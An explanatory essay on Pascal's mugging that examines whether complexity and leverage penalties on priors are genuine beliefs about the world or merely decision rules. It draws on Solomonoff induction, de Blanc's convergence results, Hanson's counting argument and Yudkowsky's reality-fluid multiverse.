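# Are Probability Penalties Beliefs or Decision Rules? The Debate over Priors, Utilities and Matching the World

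## The problem that raised the question

A probability penalty is a reduction in the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence, because of some general feature of the hypothesis. This debate concerns two such penalties. One applies to hypotheses that take a lot of information to state, and is a formal version of Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations. The other applies to hypotheses on which a single person would decide the fate of a vast number of others. Its defenders proposed it recently, largely because a standard method of choosing between actions fails without something like it. This raised the question of whether someone who adopts such a penalty is stating what the world is probably like or only adjusting how to act. The subject belongs to epistemology, the theory of belief and evidence, and to decision theory, the theory of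 rational choice, though much of the argument took place on internet forums rather than in journals.

### Credence, evidence and complexity

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior of a hypothesis is a reasoner's credence in it before taking a given piece of evidence into account. How far the evidence should move that credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

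A complexity penalty sets the prior by counting bits, the ones and zeroes of a computer program. In Solomonoff induction, a mathematical idealisation of learning from the 1960s, each hypothesis is a program that generates predictions. Its prior halves for every bit in the shortest program that generates those predictions, a length known as the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify therefore starts at 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million to one to reach even odds. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, the forum post this example comes from, points out that such evidence is easier to get than it sounds. Someone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the exact sequence becomes confident, after about a minute, of something that had a prior of about a million to one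 against.

Counting bits can also reverse a judgement of simplicity based on ordinary words. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that simulated Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, so by this measure Thor is the more complicated explanation.

Credences affect decisions through expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, an agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its value to the agent and adds up the results. The best act is the one with the highest total. A one-in-ten chance of 50 units of value is worth 5 units, and a rational agent on this theory would give up as much as 5 units for it.

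### The mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the simulation we live in to create and kill an unimaginable number of people. In the 2013 version, the stranger instead offers to save that many people for five dollars. His story is almost certainly false, but he can make the number of lives as large as he likes. If the number is large enough, multiplying it by even a minute credence gives far more than five dollars' worth of good.

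The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet however small the chance that God exists. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer, since for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinite reward and punishment are alike enough to cancel. The mugger's numbers are finite, so that answer doesn't apply.

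The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the case as a dialogue with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which exceeds the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal, who has committed himself to maximising expected utility, hands it over.

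Earlier in the same dialogue, Pascal resists a cruder version. He grants a one in a thousand chance that the mugger would bring back ten times the wallet's contents, but when the mugger raises the offer to two thousand times, Pascal replies that his credence is now much lower. This is sensible, and he loses only because he later commits to a single probability for every promise, however extravagant. The natural reply to the mugger is therefore that credence should fall as the promise grows, but it is difficult to say how fast it must fall, and why.

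### Why a complexity penalty does not help

A complexity penalty looks like a principled answer to both. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives for five dollars. A full description of his story would include the laws of the higher universe he comes from, his state of mind, and the machinery that links his world to ours. If that takes more than 332 bits, the story's prior probability is below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected number of lives saved is less than one. There is then no need to pay him, since ordinary charities do more good with five dollars.

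The answer fails because some enormous numbers are very cheap to describe. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, and the phrase "10 to the power of a googol" is nearly a complete specification of it. Larger numbers still come from a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised. A single arrow stands for exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. A double arrow repeats the operation: 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double one, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion layers high. A short program computes it. For the complexity penalty alone to neutralise promises of these sizes, the hypotheses would have to be this complicated:

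| Amount of good promised | Bits needed to bring its expected value down to one unit |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (Bostrom's happy days) | about 60 |
| A googol | about 332 |
| A googolplex | about 3.3 googol |
| 3↑↑↑3 | roughly a tower of 3s one layer shorter |

A story about magic powers could be complex enough to need the number of bits in the first two rows. The third row requires vastly more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (some 10⁸⁰), and no story short enough to tell in a conversation is that complex. If we generously assume that the stranger's world takes 1,000 bits to specify and the word "googolplex" another 100, the prior is 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³³¹. Multiplying a googolplex by that prior subtracts only 331 from an exponent of a googol, so the result is still a googolplex for every practical purpose.

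For this reason Yudkowsky objected to Bostrom's figures. He would readily assign a probability below one in 10¹⁸ to a random person having such powers. He thought the real problem arises only with numbers built by exponentiating at least twice, since the complexity penalty is itself a single exponential. He also complained that people had begun to use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal to high stakes, whether or not the probability was small. His objection to the figures is fair as a point about when a complexity penalty becomes too small to offset the stakes, but Bostrom's case still works against anyone whose credence really is one in 10 quadrillion.

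Some readers of the 2007 post replied at once that the stranger might instead kill all those people if he gets the money, so the good and bad possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly. A person who says he will save lives is at least slightly more likely to save them than to do the opposite, and when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, a difference too small to measure is enough to settle the decision. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) returns to the idea of weighing this mugger against others. It proposes a "many muggers" solution within classical decision theory, after arguing that the mugging is a deeper problem than its best-known ancestor, the St Petersburg paradox.

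### A sum that does not converge

That older paradox concerns a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The mugging is worse because the contributions can grow.

The problem therefore arises even without the stranger in the alley. An agent who gives some credence to every hypothesis that a program can express already gives some to hypotheses in which scratching one's nose saves 3↑↑↑3 lives, and rather less to those in which it saves 3↑↑↑↑3. Because utilities have no upper limit, the agent's expected utility, summed over all these hypotheses, does not converge. The sum does converge when the same agent estimates the probability that the next swan will be white, because each hypothesis gives an answer between 0 and 1 and the weights on complicated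 hypotheses shrink quickly.

Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a theorem to this effect in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. His agent gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations so far, and some computable function sets a lower bound on those probabilities. The largest output of any of the first *n* programs grows so fast with *n* that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If utility is unbounded, de Blanc can match each program that sets a new maximum with a hypothesis that fits the data and yields at least that much utility. Since the lower bound limits how fast the probabilities can shrink, infinitely many of the products of probability and utility are 1 or more in absolute size, so their sum cannot converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and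 only if it is bounded, meaning that there is a finite limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. More observations do not help, because any finite body of data leaves some of the hypotheses that prevent convergence possible.

A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility function depends on what it perceives. If that function is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent then has no basis for choosing whether to hand over the five dollars.

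### Where a repair could go

Expected utility depends on credences, utilities, and the rule that combines them. A theorist can change any of the three, and each choice has supporters.

The leverage penalty changes the credences by reducing the prior of "I can decide the fate of N people" in proportion to N. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this because few people can ever be in so unusual a position. A googolplex of lives is then multiplied by a factor of one over a googolplex, and the two cancel. In terms of de Blanc's proof, the penalty removes the computable floor, because the credences now shrink as fast as the promised numbers grow. But if saving N lives has probability 1/N for every N, each possibility contributes one life and the sum is still infinite. Yudkowsky therefore proposed applying the complexity penalty as well, which halves each contribution for every bit of complexity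 and keeps the total finite.

A bounded utility function changes the values and leaves the credences alone, and de Blanc thought it was perhaps the simplest solution. A threshold rule changes the combining rule instead, so that the agent disregards outcomes whose probability is below a set level. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, also changes the combining rule, but his aim is to make options with infinite expectations comparable. He redefines infinite sums so that they take values in the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers with many infinite quantities of different sizes. On his definition, 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly twice 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and a half chance of the St Petersburg gamble is worth less than the gamble itself, as it ought to be. His method does not shrink the mugger's finite but enormous term, so someone who adopts it and changes nothing else should still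 pay the mugger.

Three people might all keep their five dollars for different reasons. One thinks the story is inconceivably improbable, another thinks lives beyond a certain number add little value, and the third ignores remote chances on principle. An observer who saw only the refusals could not tell which reason each person had. Knowing the arithmetic would not help, because the product of probability and value is the same whether the probability or the value is divided by N.

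In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it mattered where the penalty was placed, because probability penalties "affect what we believe, not just what we do". Beliefs should ideally match the world, so he asked whether there was any way the world could be that his combined penalty would match. He had raised a similar worry in 2007, when he considered penalising hypotheses for the memory and running time that their programs would use. That penalty would also solve the mugger problem, but he asked, "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" If the penalty were a belief and not just a rule for handling muggers, it would affect other questions too. A reasoner who accepted it would have to conclude that the galaxies are probably little lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

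### What it could mean for a credence to match the world

The image of map and territory comes from a 1931 paper by Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American scientist and philosopher, who reprinted it in his 1933 book *Science and Sanity*. He was warning against confusing a representation with the thing it represents. He added that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. Later writers on rationality took a person's beliefs as the map and the rest of the world as the territory. Used this way, the image suggests testing a belief by comparing it with the world, regardless of whether the belief is convenient.

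A plain assertion is easy to test. If someone believes that there is milk in the fridge, the belief is true if there is milk and false if there isn't. A credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is harder to test, because it will either rain or stay dry, and neither outcome matches 0.7. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, illustrates the problem with a lottery. You think that your ticket has one chance in a hundred million of winning, while a man with a strange prior thinks that his has a 90 per cent chance. If he buys the ticket, neither a win nor a loss will show that some number was exactly the right one to assign. Appealing to repeated trials does not always help. The ten trillionth decimal digit of pi is a single fact with no long run, yet a person who has not computed it can sensibly bet at nine to one against its being a 4. Yudkowsky did not infer that all credences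 are equally good. A credence is a state of somebody's mind, but it is about the lottery balls, and raising it does not help anyone win.

One way to define "as good as" is with a scoring rule, a formula that gives higher scores for more credence in what turns out to be true. Under the logarithmic rule, your score is the logarithm of your credence in the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower scores are worse. If the ticket loses, you score about −0.00000001 and the man with the strange prior scores −2.3. If it wins, you score −18.4 and he scores −0.1. In this sense, one prior can be closer to the truth than another even over a single event. But nobody knows beforehand which it will be, and you and he each expect to score best with the credence you already have.

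Under this rule, someone who is already nearly sure that the mugger is lying gains almost no accuracy by becoming surer, but risks a huge penalty. If he is lying, a credence of one in a googolplex in his story scores only about 10⁻²⁰ better than a credence of 10⁻²⁰. If he is telling the truth, the lower credence scores about −2.3 googol and the higher one −46. The extra zeroes do change the decision about the five dollars. These scores don't prove the lower credence wrong, since a person whose credence really is one in a googolplex will expect that figure to score best. But they do show that finding out he lied, the likely outcome, could provide almost no support for it.

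Calibration is a looser standard that applies to many judgements together. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Checking a credence of one in a hundred this way takes at least several hundred judgements, and checking a credence of one in 3↑↑↑3 is impossible. In Yudkowsky's 2013 post, the mugger exploits this by asking whether you could really make 3↑↑↑3 statements in a row and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he could not, but still declines to raise his credence, because a minimum probability for every improbable statement would push the total above 1. If at most one of 10³⁰ rival stories can be true, giving each a probability of 10⁻²⁰ out of humility makes the total ten billion. Calibration is therefore a reason to distrust extreme confidence in general, but it gives no usable probability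 for this stranger's claim.

The remaining possibility is that a probability matches a frequency, or some other chance, that exists in the world. If 30 of the 100 marbles in an urn are red, a credence of 0.3 that the next draw will be red matches the proportion in the urn. Many people think chances in medicine or weather are facts of the same kind. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) doubt this in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*. If chance is long-run frequency, they ask how long the run must be and how chance applies to events that happen only once. If chance is a physical tendency of coins and drugs, it looks like a mysterious addition to physics. They prefer an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which starts with a person who considers "red, blue, red" exactly as likely as "blue, red, red", and likewise for every other reordering of the draws. De Finetti proved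 that anyone whose beliefs have this symmetry over an endless sequence will learn from experience as if there were an unknown chance to discover, whether or not there is one.

Commenters on the post replied that probabilities may exist in the world as well as in our models of it, and that on some readings of quantum mechanics they do. Herrmann largely agreed, saying that the theorem shows ordinary statistics can do without objective chances but doesn't rule them out. The more important limit for the mugging is that the theorem concerns sequences of similar cases, and nobody has observed a series of universes and counted how many contained a googolplex of people.

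Yudkowsky asked what territory his penalty could correspond to, thinking in terms of frequencies. He wanted to know whether any state of a single reality would make the penalty's probabilities the true frequencies, or whether the penalty could only be read as uncertainty about which reality is the actual one. On the first reading, the leverage penalty would correspond to something like the fraction of all existing people who really do control the fate of N others.

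## The view that the penalty is a belief about where you are in the world

If the leverage penalty represents the fraction of people who control the fate of N others, someone has to show that this fraction is small. Robin Hanson's argument does this by counting. It uses no premises about muggers or sums that fail to converge, and a person who had never heard of expected utility could accept it. This is the best reason to think the penalty is an ordinary belief.

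The reasoning is familiar from lotteries. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagined an oracle who knows the right prior for everything. She puts the chance that aliens will land next year and declare some random human Overlord of Earth at 0.0000007 per cent. Your own chance of becoming Overlord is that figure divided by about seven billion candidates, or one in 10¹⁸. The commenter thought the mugging had the same form, because if the stranger is telling the truth, a vast number of people exist and only one of them is standing in this alley with five dollars. On this view, the penalty is part of applying probability theory correctly, not a repair added to it.

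### Counting the deciders

Hanson's argument, as Yudkowsky set it out, requires a limit on how many people can share responsibility for an outcome. If "solely responsible" means that the chain of causes runs through no more than ten people's decisions, then at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. The argument also requires a limit on how often other people can settle someone's fate. If a decision settles your fate only when no more than about ten decisions of that size could determine how well your life goes, then other people can settle your fate at most ten times. The choice of ten is arbitrary, and a larger number would change the result only by a constant factor.

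In a finite population of M people, we can count the pairs made up of a decider and a person whose fate she decides. Each person can be the one affected in at most 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, so there are at most 100M pairs. A decider responsible for X people is in X of these pairs, so there can be at most 100M/X such deciders. That is a fraction 100/X of the population, whatever the size of M. In a population of a trillion, at most 100,000 people could each decide the fate of a billion.

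To turn the fraction into a prior, you have to start by treating yourself as a person picked at random from everyone who exists, before you look at any evidence about who you are. Yudkowsky expected everyone to grant this. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the problem, also titled *Pascal's Mugging*, describes the penalty more loosely, as a chance of roughly 1 in 10ⁿ that *someone* will have the power to affect 10ⁿ people. Hanson's count doesn't support that version, because a population of 10ⁿ can easily have one dictator. The count implies only that you are unlikely to be that dictator.

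This difference matters for an objection that Yudkowsky had raised in the comments under his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not assume that this was very unlikely just because it would kill so many people, since the number of deaths has no bearing on whether the atmosphere can burn. Hanson's count is compatible with this. A physicist on the project had a rare job, but she would have had the same job, among the same number of people, whether or not the atmosphere could burn, so her position is not evidence either way. The count lowers the odds of a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes your own position rarer, as the mugger's story does by adding a googolplex of people who are somewhere else.

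A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* tried to derive the penalty using only the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. Consider the probability that exactly N people exist, for every N. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so these probabilities cannot all stay at or above 1/N once N is large. The argument is correct, but it limits large numbers as a group, not each one individually. A reasoner can give one chance in a thousand to there being exactly 10¹⁰⁰ people, as long as she gives less to other numbers. As a reply pointed out, the complexity prior does this, since it makes 3↑↑↑3 far more probable than most numbers of about that size. The mugger will name one of these favoured numbers, so the rule doesn't ensure that his claim is penalised.

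Yudkowsky also restated the count in terms of causal graphs instead of people. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and the things they connect are called nodes. He claimed that a randomly chosen node in a finite graph has at most a 100/X chance of being in a unique position with respect to X other nodes, where "unique" allows for the same factors of ten. This version also covers muggers who offer something other than human lives. One commenter imagined a stranger offering 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips to an agent that values only paperclips. The agent cannot reason that it might just as easily have been one of the beneficiaries, because paperclips aren't agents. If everything is a node, the paperclips count too. But the agent must then think of itself as a random draw from a collection that consists mostly of things that cannot think, and it is much less obvious why it should.

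Neither version covers an infinite population, where counting people no longer gives a definite fraction. Yudkowsky replied that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity itself may be the problem.

Hanson wrote in the discussion that the post had described his old suggestion correctly, though he had not thought about it very much at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to come up with scenarios that would cause problems for it.

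### Learning that you are on Earth

Someone with a prior like this can still come to believe that they are important, at least for numbers that fit inside the visible universe, as Yudkowsky's main example shows. The galaxies we could reach contain on the order of 10⁸⁰ atoms and apparently no aliens. If the future goes well, he supposed, they might support something like 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, though he admitted that he was reusing the number of atoms for convenience. Whether this happens depends on the people of early Earth, about 10¹¹ of whom have lived so far, each for a century or so at most. Hanson's formula can be applied by replacing the ten people who share responsibility with 10¹¹ and keeping the limit of ten occasions. The prior probability of being one of these people is then about 10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

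A bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 226 doublings multiply them by about 10⁶⁸. So 226 bits of evidence are enough to reach even odds. Yudkowsky noted that the eyes send the brain about a megabit every second. A commenter complained that this treats bits of sensory data too readily as bits of evidence, and it is true that a million bits of static would tell you nothing about where you are. What matters is the likelihood ratio. But the example supplies one. If we take things at face value, only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries of life belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on Earth. The sight of your room has to be some 10⁶⁹ times more likely for one of them than for anyone else, and if practically nobody else ever sees such a room, it is. (The exponent is 69 here because this figure leaves out the allowance for ten occasions.)

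Perhaps later civilisations will run simulations of their ancestors, with 10²⁰ simulated rooms for every real room like yours. You would then probably be in a simulation, and your expected influence on the future would be smaller by a factor of 10²⁰. It could still be very large, since an equal share of 10⁸⁰ centuries among 10¹¹ people is 10⁶⁹ centuries each, and dividing by 10²⁰ leaves 10⁴⁹. Yudkowsky argued that the leverage penalty gives no one a reason to adopt this view. Someone who rejects the simulation view for other reasons can accept the penalty and still believe that she lives on Earth.

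The same arithmetic applies to people who think they are special even for Earthlings. Suppose that 10⁴ people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that saves humanity from extinction. An Earthling's chance of being one of them is 10⁴ in 10¹¹, or one in ten million, which adds about 23 bits to the 226 for being an Earthling. Nearly all the improbability therefore comes from being an Earthling. Anyone who argues from the penalty alone that they are too ordinary to be one of the ten thousand would first have to conclude that they don't live on Earth.

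So the penalty requires coherent beliefs. If you believe that you have leverage over N others, you must also believe that your experiences are about as rare as your position. This is easy when N is 10⁸⁰. But if the mugger is telling the truth, there are at least a googolplex of people, and you would have to believe that only about one in a googolplex ever experiences what you are experiencing in the alley. That is not credible, because among so many people some will hallucinate the whole encounter by chance. There may also be Boltzmann brains, minds assembled by random motions of matter, complete with false memories. Yudkowsky thought they should be far more common than people who truly have this much influence. The penalty is therefore the belief that in a world that large, almost everyone who thinks she can save a googolplex of lives is mistaken, whatever she has just seen happen to the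 sky.

One commenter argued that location as such carries no penalty, and that a genuine offer should be refused only because false ones far outnumber it. Suppose a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people holds a lottery. Catherine wins, and an official comes to ask for her identity card. But about one person in 3↑↑3, or one in 7.6 trillion, has dressed up as an official that day as a prank, to run off with people's cards. There is only one real official, while the number of pranksters is 3↑↑↑3 divided by 3↑↑3. Catherine should therefore keep her card, even if winning the prize would be 3↑↑3 times as good as losing the card would be bad. On this analysis, population size matters only because a larger population usually brings more impostors and more delusions. The commenter suspected that a clever mugger could get around this by describing a small population and offering to create 3↑↑↑3 new people once he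 has the money.

The count also depends on treating yourself as a random member of everyone who exists, and some people reason about their location differently. Another rule, which one commenter says Hanson himself endorses, favours a world in proportion to the number of observers in it who have exactly your experiences. This rule multiplies the weight of a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you by 3↑↑↑3, but leaves unchanged the weight of a world in which a single copy of you can affect 3↑↑↑3 other people. The honest mugger's world is therefore not penalised relative to an ordinary world with one copy of you and one liar. It becomes negligible only because worlds with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you, all listening to liars, become far more probable than either. Anyone who derives the penalty this way has to be nearly certain that so many copies exist, and being asked for five dollars is a strange reason to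 believe that.

### A world that the penalty could describe

Hanson's count concerns only leverage, but Yudkowsky's proposed prior also includes a complexity penalty. The leverage and complexity penalties seemed unrelated, so Yudkowsky worried that they might contradict each other. Logicians show that a set of statements is consistent by describing a model, a structure in which every statement is true. Yudkowsky looked for a model that satisfied both penalties.

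Yudkowsky started from the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV" multiverse, in which every mathematically possible structure physically exists. He supposed that each universe has a quantity of "magical reality fluid", which halves for every extra bit in the universe's program and is split equally among the universe's causal elements. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 elements, each one then has only 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's fluid. He chose a blatantly wrong name for the quantity so that he wouldn't think he had solved a problem that still confused him.

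A commenter turned this into a formula. Let K(p) be the length in bits of a program p, and let t be the number of steps it runs before it stops. The formula gives the program a weight of 2^−K(p), as in Solomonoff induction, and divides that weight equally among the steps, so each step has a weight of 2^−K(p)/t. We can picture a computer that runs every possible program by switching between them. It spends a share 2^−K(p) of its time on each program p and restarts p whenever p finishes. Each step's weight is the fraction of time the computer spends on it in the long run.

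For instance, each step of a 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps has a weight of 1/1,024,000. Each step of a 12-bit program that runs for 10 steps has a weight of 1/40,960, which is 25 times as much, even though the whole second program has a quarter of the weight of the first.

With these weights, expected utilities converge even if universes can have enormous populations. If each step contains at most one unit of value, the total value in universe p, weighted by reality-fluid, is at most t × 2^−K(p)/t. The number of steps, t, cancels out, leaving 2^−K(p). Under the usual convention that no program is the beginning of another, these amounts add up to at most 1 over all programs. Yudkowsky added that either every universe must be finite, or there must be some way to divide a finite quantity of reality-fluid among infinitely many elements. He found the picture "not entirely implausible"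 because quantum mechanics seems to contain something like it. Physicists calculate probabilities from a quantity called amplitude. On the many-worlds reading that he accepts, amplitude flows between configurations in a way that divides realness among worlds and preserves the total.

The commenter shminux objected that the Level IV multiverse is untestable, and therefore useless for justifying anything interesting, and that it confused logic with physics. He wrote that many other ideas were just as pretty and just as unjustifiable, such as a universe written by a sloppy programmer whose bugs appear to us as black holes. Yudkowsky replied that some version of the multiverse would make the true frequencies agree with the penalty, but that this did not make it true and he was not endorsing it. Another commenter suggested that the point was to show that the penalties were consistent, and perhaps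 also that they arose naturally. Yudkowsky accepted the first more than the second, because the combination still felt unnatural to him.

Some participants doubted that the multiverse is wholly untestable. One thought it predicts that a random observer will live in a very big universe, and ours seems to be very big. Another thought the simplest version had already failed, because a random observer in it should expect sudden breaks in the laws of physics, such as clothes turning into a crocodile, which we don't observe.

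Yudkowsky's reply to shminux is fair, because a model can show that a set of claims is consistent even if the model doesn't exist. But he had originally asked what territory the penalty corresponds to, and a model that may not exist doesn't answer that question. Someone who has no view about the multiverse can only treat the penalty as uncertainty about which reality is the actual one, and then needs a further reason to assign exactly these probabilities.

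Yudkowsky's reasons for favouring his multiverse are also open to question. One commenter asked why decision theory and probability theory should be allowed to constrain the space of physical models. Another found it odd to start from intuitions about saving 3↑↑↑3 people, which human values never evolved to handle, and end with conclusions about what the universe must be like. Yudkowsky had said that his multiverse appealed to him partly because the sum over all real things converges. He defended this by saying that reality may plausibly have to converge too. That is possible, but it is a hope about physics, and a convenient one for the person making the decision. Hanson's count is less open to this objection, because following it doesn't require wanting the sums to converge.

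If the weights do describe the world, they ought to affect other beliefs too, and the commenter who wrote the formula worked out how. Let n be the number of steps in a program that belong to an observer with your evidence. Given that evidence, the probability that you live in the universe p is proportional to 2^−K(p) × n/t. The density of observers like you therefore matters, not their number. You should expect a universe with many inhabited planets whose civilisations never expand, since an advanced civilisation would use up steps on lives unlike yours. The formula gives even more weight to a universe packed with computers that simulate people like you, because our own universe is almost empty by comparison. It does the same for a history in which something repeatedly sends civilisation back to the Stone Age. The commenter also found it counterintuitive that an observer whose mind takes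 more steps to run should count for more. In the formula's favour, he noted that it gives no special preference to very big universes.

None of these consequences is absurd enough to refute the formula, but they are a good test of whether someone believes it. A person who thinks reality is distributed this way should take the implication about the Stone Age seriously, while someone who only wants to keep her five dollars will feel free to ignore it.

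### Being elsewhere and being less real

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's post conflated the question of how to reason about your location with the question of how reality-fluid is distributed. The two are easy to confuse because both answers can involve dividing by the number of people. If the penalty is about location, a googolplex of people are all fully real, but you doubt that you are the one who can save them. If it is about reality-fluid, you may be quite sure that you are the one, but each person you save has only a googolplexth of their universe's reality.

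The commenter thought the post presented the penalty as reasoning about location, although its multiverse supported only the claim about reality-fluid. They considered the location version obviously wrong given updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall plan in advance instead of first estimating which of several places it is in. They found the reality-fluid version more probable, and mentioned a third version with the same mathematics, in which we simply care less about each person when there are more of them. The first two versions are both beliefs about the world, but it is hard to see what observation could tell you how real you are, in the way that looking around a room can tell you that you are an Earthling.

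Several people tried to avoid the difficulty by turning the leverage penalty into a complexity penalty. Singling out one person among N takes an address of log₂N bits, which carries a complexity penalty of 1/N. A reasoner who counts the bits needed to describe the universe and then the bits needed to find herself in it would apparently get both penalties from one principle. In 2007, a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* had already proposed weighting people this way, so that the total weight of the people in a universe could never exceed the weight of the universe itself.

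This is neater than dividing by the number of steps, but it has a flaw. A typical person needs an address of log₂N bits, though a conspicuous person can have a much shorter one. "The first person ever born" is a short description whether the population is a billion or a googolplex. A commenter who compared Yudkowsky's proposal with UDASSA, a scheme of Wei Dai's that measures addresses like this, noticed that short programs can also pick out the people who receive genuine offers from the Matrix Lord. Suppose the stranger's universe takes 1,100 bits to describe, and "the person its operator is talking to" takes another 200. The prior of being that person is then 2⁻¹³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹¹, which is far too large to offset a googolplex of lives. The penalty was supposed to make people with enormous leverage improbable, but they are among the easiest to specify.

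The sum does stay finite if the lives the stranger saves are also weighted by their addresses. But the weights then reduce how much each life contributes to the outcome, so they are no longer just a credence about where you are.

### Cases that escape the count

As Hanson predicted, people came up with scenarios. The most direct one is meant to show that high leverage need not be rare. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilisation one after another, and in each he makes an offer to a few selected people. For five dollars, he will prevent one speck of dust from entering one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets such an offer, so the penalty for believing that you are one of them is a factor of a billion, not a googolplex. Hanson's count assumed that other people can settle your fate on only ten or so occasions. But sparing you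 a speck of dust doesn't settle your fate, and any number of people in earlier simulations could each have done it. The limit on pairs therefore fails, and a googolplex of tiny benefits still adds up to an enormous one.

The case does not defeat the reality-fluid view in the same way. A universe with a googolplex of simulations has at least that many steps, so each person in it has at most a googolplexth of its weight, and the total weight of the specks that one decision prevents cannot exceed the weight of the universe. The choice between the two readings therefore matters in practice, because you should pay the Lord if the penalty is about where you are, but you can refuse if it is about how real people are.

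Other cases involve one very long life instead of many people. A man claims to have an immortality drug and a spaceship that repairs itself, and he threatens to strap you into it for the remaining 3↑↑↑3 years of the universe's life. Only two people are involved, so counting people produces no penalty. Yudkowsky answered threats of this kind by saying that such a long life consists of moments of thought, each of which needs causal nodes. By that count, you are at a very unusual point, right at the start. A commenter was not sure that the reasoning applies to moments within one life, because the Yudkowsky of 2013 remembers being the Yudkowsky of 2012 but not vice versa. It is hard to regard yourself as a random draw from the moments of your life when you know which ones you have already lived.

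Someone else replied that for the spaceship to last 3↑↑↑3 years, its chance of breaking down each year must be only about one in 3↑↑↑3, and no amount of testing could make us that sure of a machine. This argument works against a spaceship in our universe, but less well against a simulator, who can write simple laws under which nothing ever wears out.

Instead of a long life, the mugger could offer a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times more intense than an ordinary good experience. The reply was that nobody could have such a moment without a brain of something like 3↑↑↑3 atoms, so the penalty for nodes still applies. The commenter who proposed the case objected at first that the penalty concerned people, not atoms, and suggested dividing the prior by the number of bits that your action flips. Yudkowsky's restatement for causal nodes already does something close to this. But the penalty now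 covers this case only if value needs physical material in proportion to its size. That assumption is plausible for brains like ours, but it is not a fact about counting, and the mugger can tell a story in which it is false.

The case that troubled Yudkowsky most leaves out the deluded people. It is set in a world too small to contain absurd numbers of Boltzmann brains, but where people can build hypercomputers, machines without the usual limits on computation, and use them to run any number of happy lives. Nobody could mistake the experiences of the simulated people for ours, because a label saying that they are in a hypercomputer simulation floats in front of their eyes. Their lives are as real and as valuable as any others. Someone outside the machines who can influence how many of these lives there will be has as much leverage as the mugger promised, and because she sees no label, she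 can tell that she is not one of the simulated people.

Yudkowsky first replied that this was no exception. In such a world, the prior probability of being someone without a label is infinitesimal, as the penalty requires, but the missing label is evidence with an equally large likelihood ratio, so the update is reasonable. His critic accepted this but replied that if an ordinary glance can cancel the penalty, a reasoner who gives even a small credence to worlds like this should expect almost any action to have an enormous payoff, which brings back the original problem. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem. He had not considered that a world with a short description could give someone an unlimited likelihood ratio for her exact situation.

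He then suggested that the missing label might also be evidence against the world as a whole, since unlabelled people are such a tiny fraction of its population. Suppose two worlds have equal priors, and one contains only 10¹¹ unlabelled people while the other contains the same 10¹¹ plus a googolplex of labelled ones. If you are a random person and you see no label, the odds shift against the second world by roughly a googolplex to 10¹¹, and the penalty returns at full strength. But Yudkowsky saw that this reasoning resembles the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early members of it. Many people reject that argument, and any of them who want to keep the leverage penalty have to explain why a missing label is evidence about population size but being born early is not.

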